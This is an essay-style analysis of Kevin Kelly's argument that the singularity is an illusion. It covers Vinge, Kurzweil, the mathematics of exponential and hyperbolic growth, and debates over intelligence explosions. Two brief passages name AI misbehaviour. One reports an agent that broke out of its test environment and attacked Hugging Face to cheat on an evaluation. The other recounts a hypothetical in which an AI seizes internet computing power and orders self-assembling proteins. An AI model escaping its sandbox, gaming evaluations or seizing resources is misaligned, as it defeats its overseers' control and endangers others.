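# Kevin Kelly's essay "The Singularity Is Always Near"

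## What the essay says and whom it answers

The technological singularity is a proposed future point at which technological change, usually driven by AI, becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. In February 2006 Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, argued that it will never arrive. The title of his essay, *The Singularity Is Always Near*, plays on *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book from the year before. Kelly claims that anyone standing on a curve of exponential growth (growth with a constant doubling time) sees a wall rising just ahead, and that the wall stays just as far ahead as they move along the curve. He reposted the essay in early 2026 because, he wrote, people still believed they were living through a singularity.

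Kelly was the founding executive editor of Wired from 1992 to 1999. He launched his blog, The Technium, in 2005, according to the *Biography* on his website. In his introductory post, *My Search for the Meaning of Tech*, he wrote that he had "reluctantly coined" the blog's name. By "technium" he means hardware, law, culture, social institutions and everything else human minds produce, treated as one system with its own dynamics. He was using the blog to work towards a book, and he told readers to expect half-thoughts, early drafts and changes of mind. The singularity essay fits that description. It is quick and uses its terms loosely, and some of the later argument about it depends on that looseness.

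### The two accounts Kelly had in view

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four ways it could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He was confident largely because computer hardware had been improving steadily.

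Vinge argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, it will speed up. Those minds could create still greater minds in less time, leading to a runaway. He compared this to the human advance over animals, which adapt only as fast as natural selection can test designs on living creatures. People can run the trials in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster again would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the animals, and existing models of the world would then be useless. Vinge reported that science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had already met "an opaque wall across the future". He also allowed that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers thought, hardware might level off first and the runaway might never start.

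Kurzweil (2005) used charts to make his case in *The Singularity Is Near*. He defined the singularity as a period, not a moment, in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life changes irreversibly. He estimated that the pace of technical innovation doubles every decade and the power of information technology about every year. At that rate, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of its opening years. He expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, and that people would later merge with their machines.

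Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, rests on a calculation about hardware. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of AI, reconstructed the steps in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ computations per second and the world would spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing. That would pay for a billion thousand-dollar units, so a single year's new machines would match all of humanity. He chose a later point on this smooth curve for the singularity, the mid-2040s, when a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ computations per second and each year's machines would have a billion times humanity's capacity, because only then did he think the change would be profound enough. AI Impacts found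 it unclear why the break should come at a billion times humanity's capacity and not when machines first match it.

Kelly summarizes Kurzweil's scheme roughly. He dates the singularity to "about 2040" and describes it as the moment when computer intelligence overtakes human intelligence, but in Kurzweil's scheme machines reach the human level well over a decade before the singularity.

### Three meanings of one word

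Some of the confusion is older than the essay. When Kelly interviewed Vinge for Wired, in *Singular Visionary* (1995), he defined a singularity as the point at which a mathematical function goes infinite, and asked what that would mean for a culture. Vinge's answer had nothing to do with infinity. If people ever make machines as smart as themselves, he said, machines smarter than any human will soon follow, and the word "singularity" fits because everything beyond that point is unknowable. (He also said that, if he was right, it would happen within fifty years, which from 1995 gives Kurzweil's date.)

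That short exchange contains three separate ideas, and Kelly's essay runs them together.

One sense of "singularity", the mathematical one, is growth that reaches infinity. Kurzweil explains it in his book with the function y = 1/x, in which y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Applied to history, it would mean that some measure of progress becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil denies that this will happen. He writes that growth rates will stay finite and that technology will only *appear* to expand at infinite speed to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

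Another is a limit to prediction, which Vinge stressed for the rest of his career. In a 2008 interview with the technology writer David Orban, published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he believed more strongly than most people that nobody can see past the singularity, and remarked that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon. Kurzweil finds it hard to look beyond the singularity but thinks people can still say meaningful things about what comes after it.

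The last is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design smarter machines, which design even smarter ones. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that the first machine to surpass people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. Vinge quotes Good at length and calls superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

Any one of these could happen without the others. An intelligence explosion might level off. The future might become unforeseeable without superhuman machines, and Vinge thought that John von Neumann, who spoke of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, had only ordinary technical progress in mind. Computing power might double every year for decades while people went on forecasting the future fairly well. So an argument that refutes one of these ideas may not refute the other two.

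Kelly's account of black holes shows how the ideas got mixed. He writes that an object falling into a black hole passes a point beyond which no information about it can escape, and he calls that point the singularity. Physicists call it the event horizon. The singularity is at the centre, where density in theory becomes infinite. Kurzweil's book gets this distinction right, describing the horizon as finite in size and the forces as finite anywhere one could measure them. Kelly's description is therefore a good picture of a limit to prediction, with nothing infinite in it, but in the next paragraph he attaches it to a curve of machine intelligence that seems to head up to infinity. Kurzweil answered the essay that May in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), opening with the point that the metaphor refers to the event horizon.

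### The Rapture and the four objections

Kelly ends his summary of Kurzweil with the promise that anyone who lives until 2040 will be immortal, because superintelligence will be able to copy, move or repair their mind for ever. This reminds him of the Rapture, the belief among some Christians that when Jesus returns, believers will rise straight into heaven without dying. He writes that both hopes depend on a single sudden event, expected soon, after which people will have repaired bodies and wise, intact minds. Kelly, who became a Christian in Jerusalem in 1979 and declared a strong faith in God in his first post on The Technium, is not mocking religion. He uses the comparison to introduce the assumptions he wants to criticize, and does not argue that it proves the singularity false.

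Kelly also writes that some critics call the singularity "the Spike" to hint at the Christian apocalypse. That origin is doubtful, because *The Spike* is the title of two books by the Australian scholar Damien Broderick, which Kurzweil describes as studies of extreme technological acceleration. Kurzweil also thanks Broderick as an expert reader.

The comparison fits Kurzweil better than Vinge, though even Kurzweil was more guarded than Kelly makes him sound. He wrote that people would live as long as they want, and noted that this is not quite the same as living for ever. Vinge made no such promise. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and added that it might not be the most frightening one.

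Kelly then sets out four objections.

Kelly argues that AI does not ensure immortality. A self may not be portable, people may not much like the eternal bodies engineers offer them, and superintelligence alone may not overcome death quickly. Vinge had raised a similar worry about the self in the 1995 interview. He said that nobody could bear to live for ever without growing, and that a person who had grown a million times over would resemble the original about as much as an adult resembles a zygote. When Kelly replied that this sounded like birth, Vinge said, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly." Kelly later developed his doubt about superintelligence into a case against what he calls thinkism, the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems quickly, without experiments.

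The second objection is that a mind may be unable to build a smarter one. For the chain to start, people must build a mind that is smarter than theirs and can itself build a smarter mind. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but still cannot make anything smarter than itself, and Kelly says it is only an assumption that humans can.

Kelly then makes the argument behind the essay's title, that the mathematical singularity is an illusion. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere along its length, so anyone who plots it up to the present sees it shoot upwards at the end. People in any earlier age could have drawn the same chart and concluded that the singularity was near.

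Finally, Kelly argues that nobody can perceive such a transition from within it, because only someone who has already reached the new level has the means to see it. His example is language, which he thinks came on so gradually that the people acquiring it didn't notice. He tells a joke about cavemen round a campfire, one of whom suddenly realises that they are all *talking* but cannot get the others to see why he is so excited.

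Kelly calls this last objection the most important, despite the title. In his argument about curves, he says there is no special point to wait for, but in this one, about perception, he expects a real change, a "phase shift" to a new level of organisation that people will recognise only afterwards. He expects the next hundred years to feel ordinary while it happens, whereas Vinge expected the change to come faster than any previous technical revolution. The two hold similar views on whether people could understand what lies beyond it.

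### The 2026 repost

Kelly changed very little in the 2026 version, twenty years later. The most visible addition is a short preface in square brackets, in which he calls the singularity "an ongoing illusion". He writes that it will always look as if it is about to happen, even if the shift has already taken place, so it is always near and never comes. The preface combines two of his earlier objections, the argument about curves (the singularity is always near) and the argument about perception (the shift may already have happened).

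He also tidied the opening. He replaced the "visceral sense" that people were experiencing something like a singularity with the plainer statement that they seem to be experiencing one. After the campfire joke he added a sentence explaining that the scene could never happen, because singularities are visible only in retrospect. The joke needed this explanation because, read literally, it shows a caveman noticing the transition while it is happening, which Kelly says nobody can do.

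The argument is otherwise the same as in 2006. Kelly still uses computers and the World Wide Web as his examples of the transformation in progress, still gives Kurzweil's date as "about 2040", and still imagines someone a thousand years from now drawing a chart in the year 3006. He added nothing about the AI systems that appeared in between.

Kelly made a more interesting revision in the comments on his Substack newsletter, where he had also posted the essay. A reader objected that the singularity was really about phase transitions, not rates of growth. A phase transition is an abrupt change in how a system is organised, and it can occur even when the underlying cause changes smoothly. Kelly agreed. He wrote that the old idea of a singularity was about a transition of that kind, like the horizon of a black hole, and that people, himself included, had since conflated it with the intelligence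 explosion that was supposed to bring it about. He said it would be better to separate the two, and added that a phase transition could come "any day now".

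## Whether growth always looks as if it is about to become infinite

Kelly's argument about curves starts from something true. Suppose a quantity begins at x0 and doubles every d years. After t years it has reached

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Someone who draws the same curve s years later gets x(t + s) = 2^(s/d) · x(t), the old curve multiplied by a constant. If they rescale the vertical axis to fit the page, the two charts look identical.

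If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten years, so growth in the last ten years takes up about 97% of the height of a chart with a linear scale, whether the chart ends in 1970, 2006 or 2050. The bend in the curve also moves with the chart's end date. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable. But on a square chart covering forty years of this growth, the curve becomes steeper than 45 degrees about seven and a half years before the right-hand edge. The knee would therefore be in 1977 on a chart ending in 1985, and in 2017 on one ending in 2025.

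Kelly added pictures to the essay that illustrate the same point, taken from Philip Winston's post *The Singularity is Always Steep*. As Kelly describes them on The Technium, the first shows progress turning vertical in thirty years' time. When Winston extends the curve by another ten years, the point that had looked vertical becomes part of the flat section, and the curve looks vertical at the new edge instead. The same thing happens with each further extension. The last picture uses a logarithmic scale, and the curve no longer looks vertical.

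Kelly concludes that every point on the curve is a singularity and that the word is therefore meaningless. The pictures support only the weaker claim that no point on the curve stands out by its shape. He also writes, wrongly, that an ordinary chart shows an "infinite slope" wherever it ends. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by 41% each year, and its slope is finite everywhere.

### The Countdown chart

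Exponential growth makes a straight line on a semi-log chart, where time runs on an ordinary scale and the other axis is logarithmic. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log x = log x0 + (t/d) · log 2, which rises by the same amount every year. Kelly mistakenly writes that exponential growth is straight on a log-log chart, where both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on a log-log chart represents a power law, such as x = t³.

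The slip matters because Kelly's main exhibit is a log-log chart, and it does not show exponential growth. The chart, which Kurzweil calls "Countdown to Singularity", plots great events from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long it took for the next one to follow. Cells came two billion years after the origin of life, and the World Wide Web came fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line.

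A line with a slope of 1 on this chart means that each gap is a fixed share of the time remaining until the present. If the share is a half, an event 3,200 years ago is followed by events 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years ago. The events get closer together without limit as they approach zero. Whoever draws the chart chooses the date that counts as zero, and Kurzweil chose the present.

Kevin Drum, a blogger who agreed with most of Kurzweil's book, complained in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) that the chart "cheats" by stopping about thirty years earlier. He extended the line to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. By that reasoning, he wrote, the singularity should be imminent, not forty years away. Kelly reprinted the extended chart as evidence that the singularity always seems to be happening now.

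Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". In an e-mail that Drum added to his post, he explained that a logarithmic time axis cannot extend into the future, and that he had meant the chart only to show that change had sped up in the past. But he wrote that one may extend a straight line on a semi-log chart after checking that the growth will not reach a limit.

Kurzweil is right about the axis. The line makes every gap a share of the time before the present, so a point one month back must have a gap shorter than a month, and Drum would have got the same result in any month of any year. But Kurzweil's rule also undermines his own chart. His book plots the same events again with time on an ordinary scale and the gaps still on a logarithmic one, the kind of chart he says one may extend. If the line is straight on the first chart, it must curve on the second, falling gently for billions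 of years and then plunging at the right-hand edge. For a trend worth extending, he points to different data, on how long inventions such as the telephone and television took to reach mass use.

The events also don't lead to 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. The personal computer arrived about thirty years before the book, and the next event came fourteen years later, which was roughly half the time remaining until the book. If the countdown runs to 2045 instead, those fourteen years are only a fifth of the time remaining, while the ancient points hardly move, so the recent end of the line bends. The line is therefore straight only if zero is set at about the year in which Kurzweil drew it, which is a reason to suspect the list of events.

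### What Benjamin Franklin would have drawn

Kelly claims that if Benjamin Franklin had made the same chart in 1800, it would have shown the singularity arriving in 1800, because the line is the same all the way along. Franklin died in 1790, but the claim does not depend on him. We can test it with a made-up list of great events that happened 3,200, 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years before 2006, by comparing the view from 2006 with the view from 1806.

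| Event | Years to next event | Gap as a share of time elapsed by 2006 | Gap as a share of time elapsed by 1806 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1195 BC | 1,600 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AD 406 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1206 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1606 | 200 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Measured back from 2006, the shares are equal and the line is straight, but measured back from 1806, the shares rise and the line bends because the recent gaps are too long for a countdown to that year. If Franklin had noticed that the gaps kept halving, he would have expected the next ones to last 100, 50 and 25 years, and so on. Those gaps add up to 200 years, so his chart would have pointed to 2006.

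Franklin would get a straight line to his own day only by adding events in about 1706, 1756 and 1781. He could easily have chosen Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, his own invention of the lightning rod around 1750, and the first balloon flight with people aboard in 1783. Someone compiling a list in 2006 might group all of these under "the industrial revolution", a single point on Kurzweil's chart. So Kelly may well be right about what Franklin would have drawn, but the cause would be the way people choose events, not the shape of exponential curves.

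Kurzweil expected the objection that the straight line depends on his own choice of events, so he plotted fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. They all show the same acceleration. This answers the worry that Kurzweil's choices are unusual, but modern compilers all look back from nearly the same date and could share a bias towards the recent past. The chart's design also makes any such list look more orderly. The gap between two past events can never be longer than the time since the first of them, so no point can lie above the diagonal. A list with about as many events in the last hundred years as in the nine hundred before that, and so on back, will run roughly parallel to the diagonal.

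A list of great events compiled around 1800 would be a better test, but neither Kelly nor Kurzweil offers one. The physicist Theodore Modis, who merged the lists into 28 milestones that Kurzweil also plotted, did not expect a singularity. He suggested instead that the rate of change might soon begin to slow (Modis 2012).

### Why a smooth curve can still matter

In his reply of May 2006, Kurzweil concedes most of the mathematics. He agrees that an exponential looks the same everywhere, that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He says that infinity is irrelevant to his event horizon, but denies that the change is therefore an illusion.

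Kelly's example is the internet. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network went from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The curve had the same shape on a logarithmic chart, but this time the growth changed the world.

This is a good answer wherever some level matters for reasons outside the chart. An exponential reaches a given level L after d · log₂(L/x0) years, and that date stays fixed as time passes. Kurzweil's book gives the example of lily pads that double every few days. They cover less than 1% of a lake when its owner goes on holiday, and seven doublings later they cover all of it and the fish are dead. No point on the lily pads' curve is special, but the size of the lake determines when they cover it. For machines, the level Kurzweil chooses is the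 computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he puts at 10¹⁶ computations per second. That figure may be wrong, or computing power may not be what counts, but Kelly's argument about the curve doesn't support either objection.

The reply does undercut some of Kurzweil's own language. His book describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", but an exponential has no such phase. With a constant doubling time, the percentage by which technology improves each year stays the same while the absolute amount keeps rising. Whether life would feel increasingly disrupted depends on which of these people respond to. Kelly assumes it is the percentage and Kurzweil assumes it is the amount, but neither defends his assumption.

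### Growth that does have a date

The discussion so far has assumed a constant doubling time. Kurzweil's book claims that in information technology the growth rate itself grows exponentially, because cheaper and better machines attract more investment. Such a curve is still finite at every date, but it bends upwards on a semi-log chart, as Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* explains for faster-than-exponential growth in general. A careful observer could therefore tell an early stage from a late one.

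Hyperbolic growth always looks as if it is about to become infinite. In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the quantity, dx/dt = kx. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, it is proportional to the square of the quantity, dx/dt = kx², and the solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which becomes infinite when t reaches T. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5, and infinitely many doublings take 40 years in total. Mathematicians call the end point a finite-time singularity.

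Kelly's argument fails for this curve. Someone at the start is 40 years from the end, someone at year 20 is 20 years from it, and someone at year 39 is one year from it. The time remaining is always twice the next doubling time, so observers anywhere on the curve would calculate the same date. Kelly calls the singularity "a traveling mirage that moves along with us", but on this curve the date stays fixed as the observer approaches it. The Countdown chart shows the same kind of acceleration, because each gap is a fixed share of the time remaining. Kelly's argument about exponential growth therefore does not apply to the chart he used to illustrate it.

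*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI that improves AI, starts from the formula economists usually use, dA/dt = kA^r, where A measures the ability of the AI. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and when r is even slightly above 1, growth reaches infinity at a definite date. The paper shows that this sharp division comes partly from the choice of formula. If dA/dt = A · log A, growth eventually outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time. To tell whether growth will reach infinity at a definite date, one adds up the time needed for each small gain in A, without limit, and checks whether the total is finite.

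Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the feedback loop keeps getting faster. If each round of improvement takes at least a month, a year holds at most twelve rounds, and twelve finite gains cannot produce an infinite result. The paper's author also doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. On this view, a model that predicts a finite-time singularity must stop working before the predicted date.

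### The doomsday that came due

One such date, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in the journal Science, gave it as the day the human population would become infinite. They reasoned that people join together against the dangers of their environment, so a larger population can grow faster. The mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, contrasts this with bacteria in ideal conditions, which double every few hours at a steady rate. She writes that people have an advantage over bacteria because they can think.

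The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted their curve to 24 historical estimates of population. Their formula, in rounded form, is 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. For 1960 that gives 2.7 billion people, when the real figure was about 3 billion. The formula implied a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

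The formula did well for about three decades. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it became less accurate only around 1993. By 2016 its estimate was more than 16 billion people, over twice the real number. The formula was based on the assumption that larger and more capable populations would keep growing faster. Cohen attributes its failure to people choosing to have fewer children. The world's birth rate is now probably too low to keep the population steady in the long run, according to IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

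Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says that von Foerster meant the doomsday tongue-in-cheek. He expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

Kelly was right about the outcome in this case, since the population never became infinite, but his explanation does not fit. The published date stayed fixed for 66 years instead of receding as people approached it, and from the 1990s the population was visibly dropping below the curve. The forecast failed because the feedback behind the growth weakened, which nobody could have learned from the shape of the curve alone.

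*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarizes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who looked at population and economic growth over the last million years. He found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the size of the population, and his model produced hyperbolic growth in both population and productivity. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology supported more people. This feedback lasted until birth rates fell and better technology no longer led to a larger population.

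AI might restore hyperbolic growth, because a company that makes its AI more efficient can run more copies on the same computers, adding research labour without waiting for the human population to grow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines a model in which research labour equals total computing power multiplied by the AI's efficiency. Growth in this model becomes hyperbolic if the benefit of the extra labour outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The symmetry of exponential curves has no bearing on whether the benefit is large enough.

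Searching for a hyperbolic curve in data on AI can easily mislead. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking blog post from early 2026, Cam Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five measures: scores on a broad knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Only the count of papers pointed to a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. A straight line fitted the other four better, and Pedersen concluded that machines were improving steadily while human excitement about them was accelerating. But test scores cannot rise above 100%, and there were only two data points for code. Pedersen had also taken the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

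## The arguments from analogy and from the pace of experiments

Kelly's argument that people can't see a transition from within it rests on comparisons, not on any curve. Besides using the cavemen round the campfire, he imagines on The Technium how a mind's development would look to a single neuron. The neuron would see other neurons slowly gather, but no moment at which a mind appeared. Esther Dyson, a technology investor and writer, suggested to him a comparison with waking up. She said that dreamers don't know they could wake, and that they understand what happened only when they look back.

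These comparisons make it plausible that a large change could go unnoticed while it is under way, but they are poor evidence that large changes usually do. A neuron perceives nothing, so we can learn little about people from its failure to see a mind, because people can take measurements, keep records and compare notes. Nobody knows what the first speakers noticed. Waking up is a better example of something people understand only in retrospect, but it takes seconds and the sleeper knows immediately afterwards, whereas Kelly's forecast covers a hundred years.

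Some transitions were obvious at once. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, newspapers were writing about the atomic age. A change that no one notices at the time can also do great harm. Even if the first speakers didn't notice that they were acquiring language, their descendants helped wipe out many of the large animals they hunted.

Habit is a more ordinary reason why people might overlook a transition, but it explains only why they stop remarking on a change, whereas Kelly's argument depends on their being unable to perceive it. In a discussion of Kelly's essay under Snarkmarket's 2009 blog post *The Perpetual History of Covert Wonder*, one commenter remarked that a computer beating people at chess had seemed a great threshold until it happened, and then seemed like nothing much. But people did notice at the time. Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 was news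 around the world, and people got used to it afterwards.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects people to get used to much larger changes. *The Gentle Singularity*, which he published in June 2025, describes technological progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is very close to Kelly's point. Altman predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each new wonder would soon become routine. But he also wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, and imagined robots running the supply chain that makes more robots. So someone can agree that progress is a smooth curve, and even that daily life will feel ordinary, and still expect machines far more capable than people.

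*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The week before, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on an evaluation. Elon Musk also declared that the singularity had arrived. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed because the agent was still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut it down. All three were looking at the same events, and much of their disagreement was about what "singularity" means.

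Kelly's theory can't settle this dispute. If people notice nothing, he can say they are inside the transition, and if they announce that it has come, he can say they have fallen for the illusion. Because his theory fits both outcomes, neither is evidence for it.

### A phase transition "any day now"

The reader who brought up phase transitions under Kelly's Substack repost accepted his argument for smooth exponentials, but pointed out that it concerns only the rate of change. For example, a freezer can remove heat from water at a steady rate, and a chart of the heat removed will be a straight line that doesn't show when ice forms. Redrawing the axes, as Kelly does, can't show whether such a transition is coming.

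When Kelly conceded that such an abrupt transition could come "any day now", he removed much of the support for his forecast that life would seem ordinary for a century. His essay had always described a "phase shift" and a change in the rules of the game, but the analogies of the neuron and the cavemen made it plausible that people would miss the shift because each step was so small, which would not be true of an abrupt one. Kelly could still appeal to Dyson's dreamers, who don't foresee waking however sudden it is. But dreamers soon realize that they are awake, so the analogy doesn't support a century of not noticing. He did not say whether he still held to the forecast.

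### The day after a smarter machine

In *Thinkism*, published in The Technium in September 2008, Kelly gives a different reason to doubt sudden change. He accepts that people can build a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one, quite possibly well before 2045. But he says that if such a machine appeared on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, "not much" would happen the next day.

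He contrasts this with a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a group that promoted work on superhuman AI. In that scenario, the new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, then works out how artificial proteins fold in a few more. It e-mails orders to laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny device for building more advanced devices.

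Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data aren't there. Getting them requires experiments, which take days, months or years on living things because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A machine could simulate a cell at high speed, but someone would still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly therefore expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, but not to produce instant discoveries in the first day or even the first year.

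Suppose a project takes N rounds, each with h months of thinking and e months of experiment, so that it lasts N(h + e) months. With 20 rounds, and three months each for thinking and experiment, it takes ten years. A machine that thinks instantly reduces h to zero but still needs five years. Kelly is right that faster thinking has a limited effect, and it helps less when more of the time is spent waiting for results. But this calculation treats N and e as fixed.

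Michael Anissimov, a futurist who worked for the Singularity Institute, argued in *Think Twice* (2013) that both can shrink. A better mind would choose better experiments, and might learn as much from ten as a lesser mind would from a thousand. With better sensors, it could use ten cells where a cruder experiment needs a million. It could also run many experiments side by side. Anissimov describes a laboratory robot that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. If better choices cut the imaginary project from 20 rounds to five, the remaining five years would become fifteen months.

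He adds that people are often slow to use what they already have. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes good enough to reveal cells came only in the seventeenth century. The Greeks built a geared astronomical calculator around 100 BC, and nothing as complex followed for about 1,400 years. These delays show that a civilisation can have most of the parts it needs and fail to combine them, though a lack of money or skilled workers may explain the delays as well as a lack of intelligence does. Anissimov concedes this about the gears.

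His best historical example is the Second World War, which produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. He guesses that innovation was three or four times faster than before the war. Physical processes were no quicker in 1943 than in 1933, so they can't have been holding innovation back. But the bomb required enormous factories, which fits Kelly's view that results take work as well as thought.

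Anissimov is less convincing when he imagines that months of calendar time would no longer matter to a mind running ten million times faster than a human one. Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide. Such a mind would experience that day as some 27,000 years, so thinking faster would make the wait seem longer. There are also experiments that none of his methods would speed up. A laboratory can test a thousand drugs against ageing side by side, but it still has to wait two or three years to see how long the mice live, and much longer for people.

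Anissimov and Kelly agree on more than their tone suggests. Anissimov accepts that physical experiments must confirm any model, and Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science, though neither estimates by how much. If AI made biology ten times faster, little would change the next day, but a century's progress would take a decade. Kelly ends by telling his readers that they can relax, which doesn't follow from an argument that the change will take years instead of hours.

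### Mathematics and proteins

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow, so mathematics is a good test of what thinking alone can do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The same day Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

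In *Thinkism*, Kelly had criticized a remark by the Singularity Institute that even humans could probably solve the problems in its scenario if they had hundreds of years to think. Humans had already had 167 years to think about the Riemann hypothesis, and they weren't missing any experiment. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

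So Kelly was wrong if he meant that intelligence alone never solves important problems. But his examples came from biology and physics, where the argument is much stronger. Even in mathematics, people will take far longer to understand the proof than computers took to check it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that independent groups confirmed the proof by computer within a day, but that when Alpöge tried to produce a version people could read, it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable.

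Proteins are a more direct test, because the scenario that Kelly ridiculed included an AI that solved protein folding in a few hours. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had spent half a century trying to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's DeepMind laboratory, predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could determine them. It takes minutes or hours to predict a shape that a laboratory might need months or years to determine. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins.

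But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades and deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, as well as from huge collections of protein sequences. Measuring its accuracy also depended on experiments, because the organisers of a competition compared its predictions with structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published. Kelly was right that the data had to come first, but he overlooked that scientists may already have done the slow part. Once the archive was large enough, a machine could learn from it a method that people had failed to find, and every prediction after that was quick.

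How far this applies to other problems depends on how much of the necessary data already exists. Kelly thinks scientists have nowhere near enough data on ageing, and AlphaFold does little to change that. A protein's shape can suggest a drug, but researchers still have to test the drug on patients.

### Many kinds of mind

In 2006 Kelly had argued that no moment on the curve is special, and in 2008 that a smarter machine would still have to wait for experiments. By 2017 he was questioning whether "smarter" means anything. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an article for Wired that he also posted on his own site as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, makes five counter-claims:

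1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either, because no design can be the best at everything.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to copy human thinking in another material. A computer built from silicon can't run the same thoughts at the same speed as a brain, and people can already make a human in nine months.
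4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress. This is the argument of *Thinkism* again, with the addition that a simulation can run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out.

Kelly also claimed that there was no evidence of exponential improvement in AI itself.

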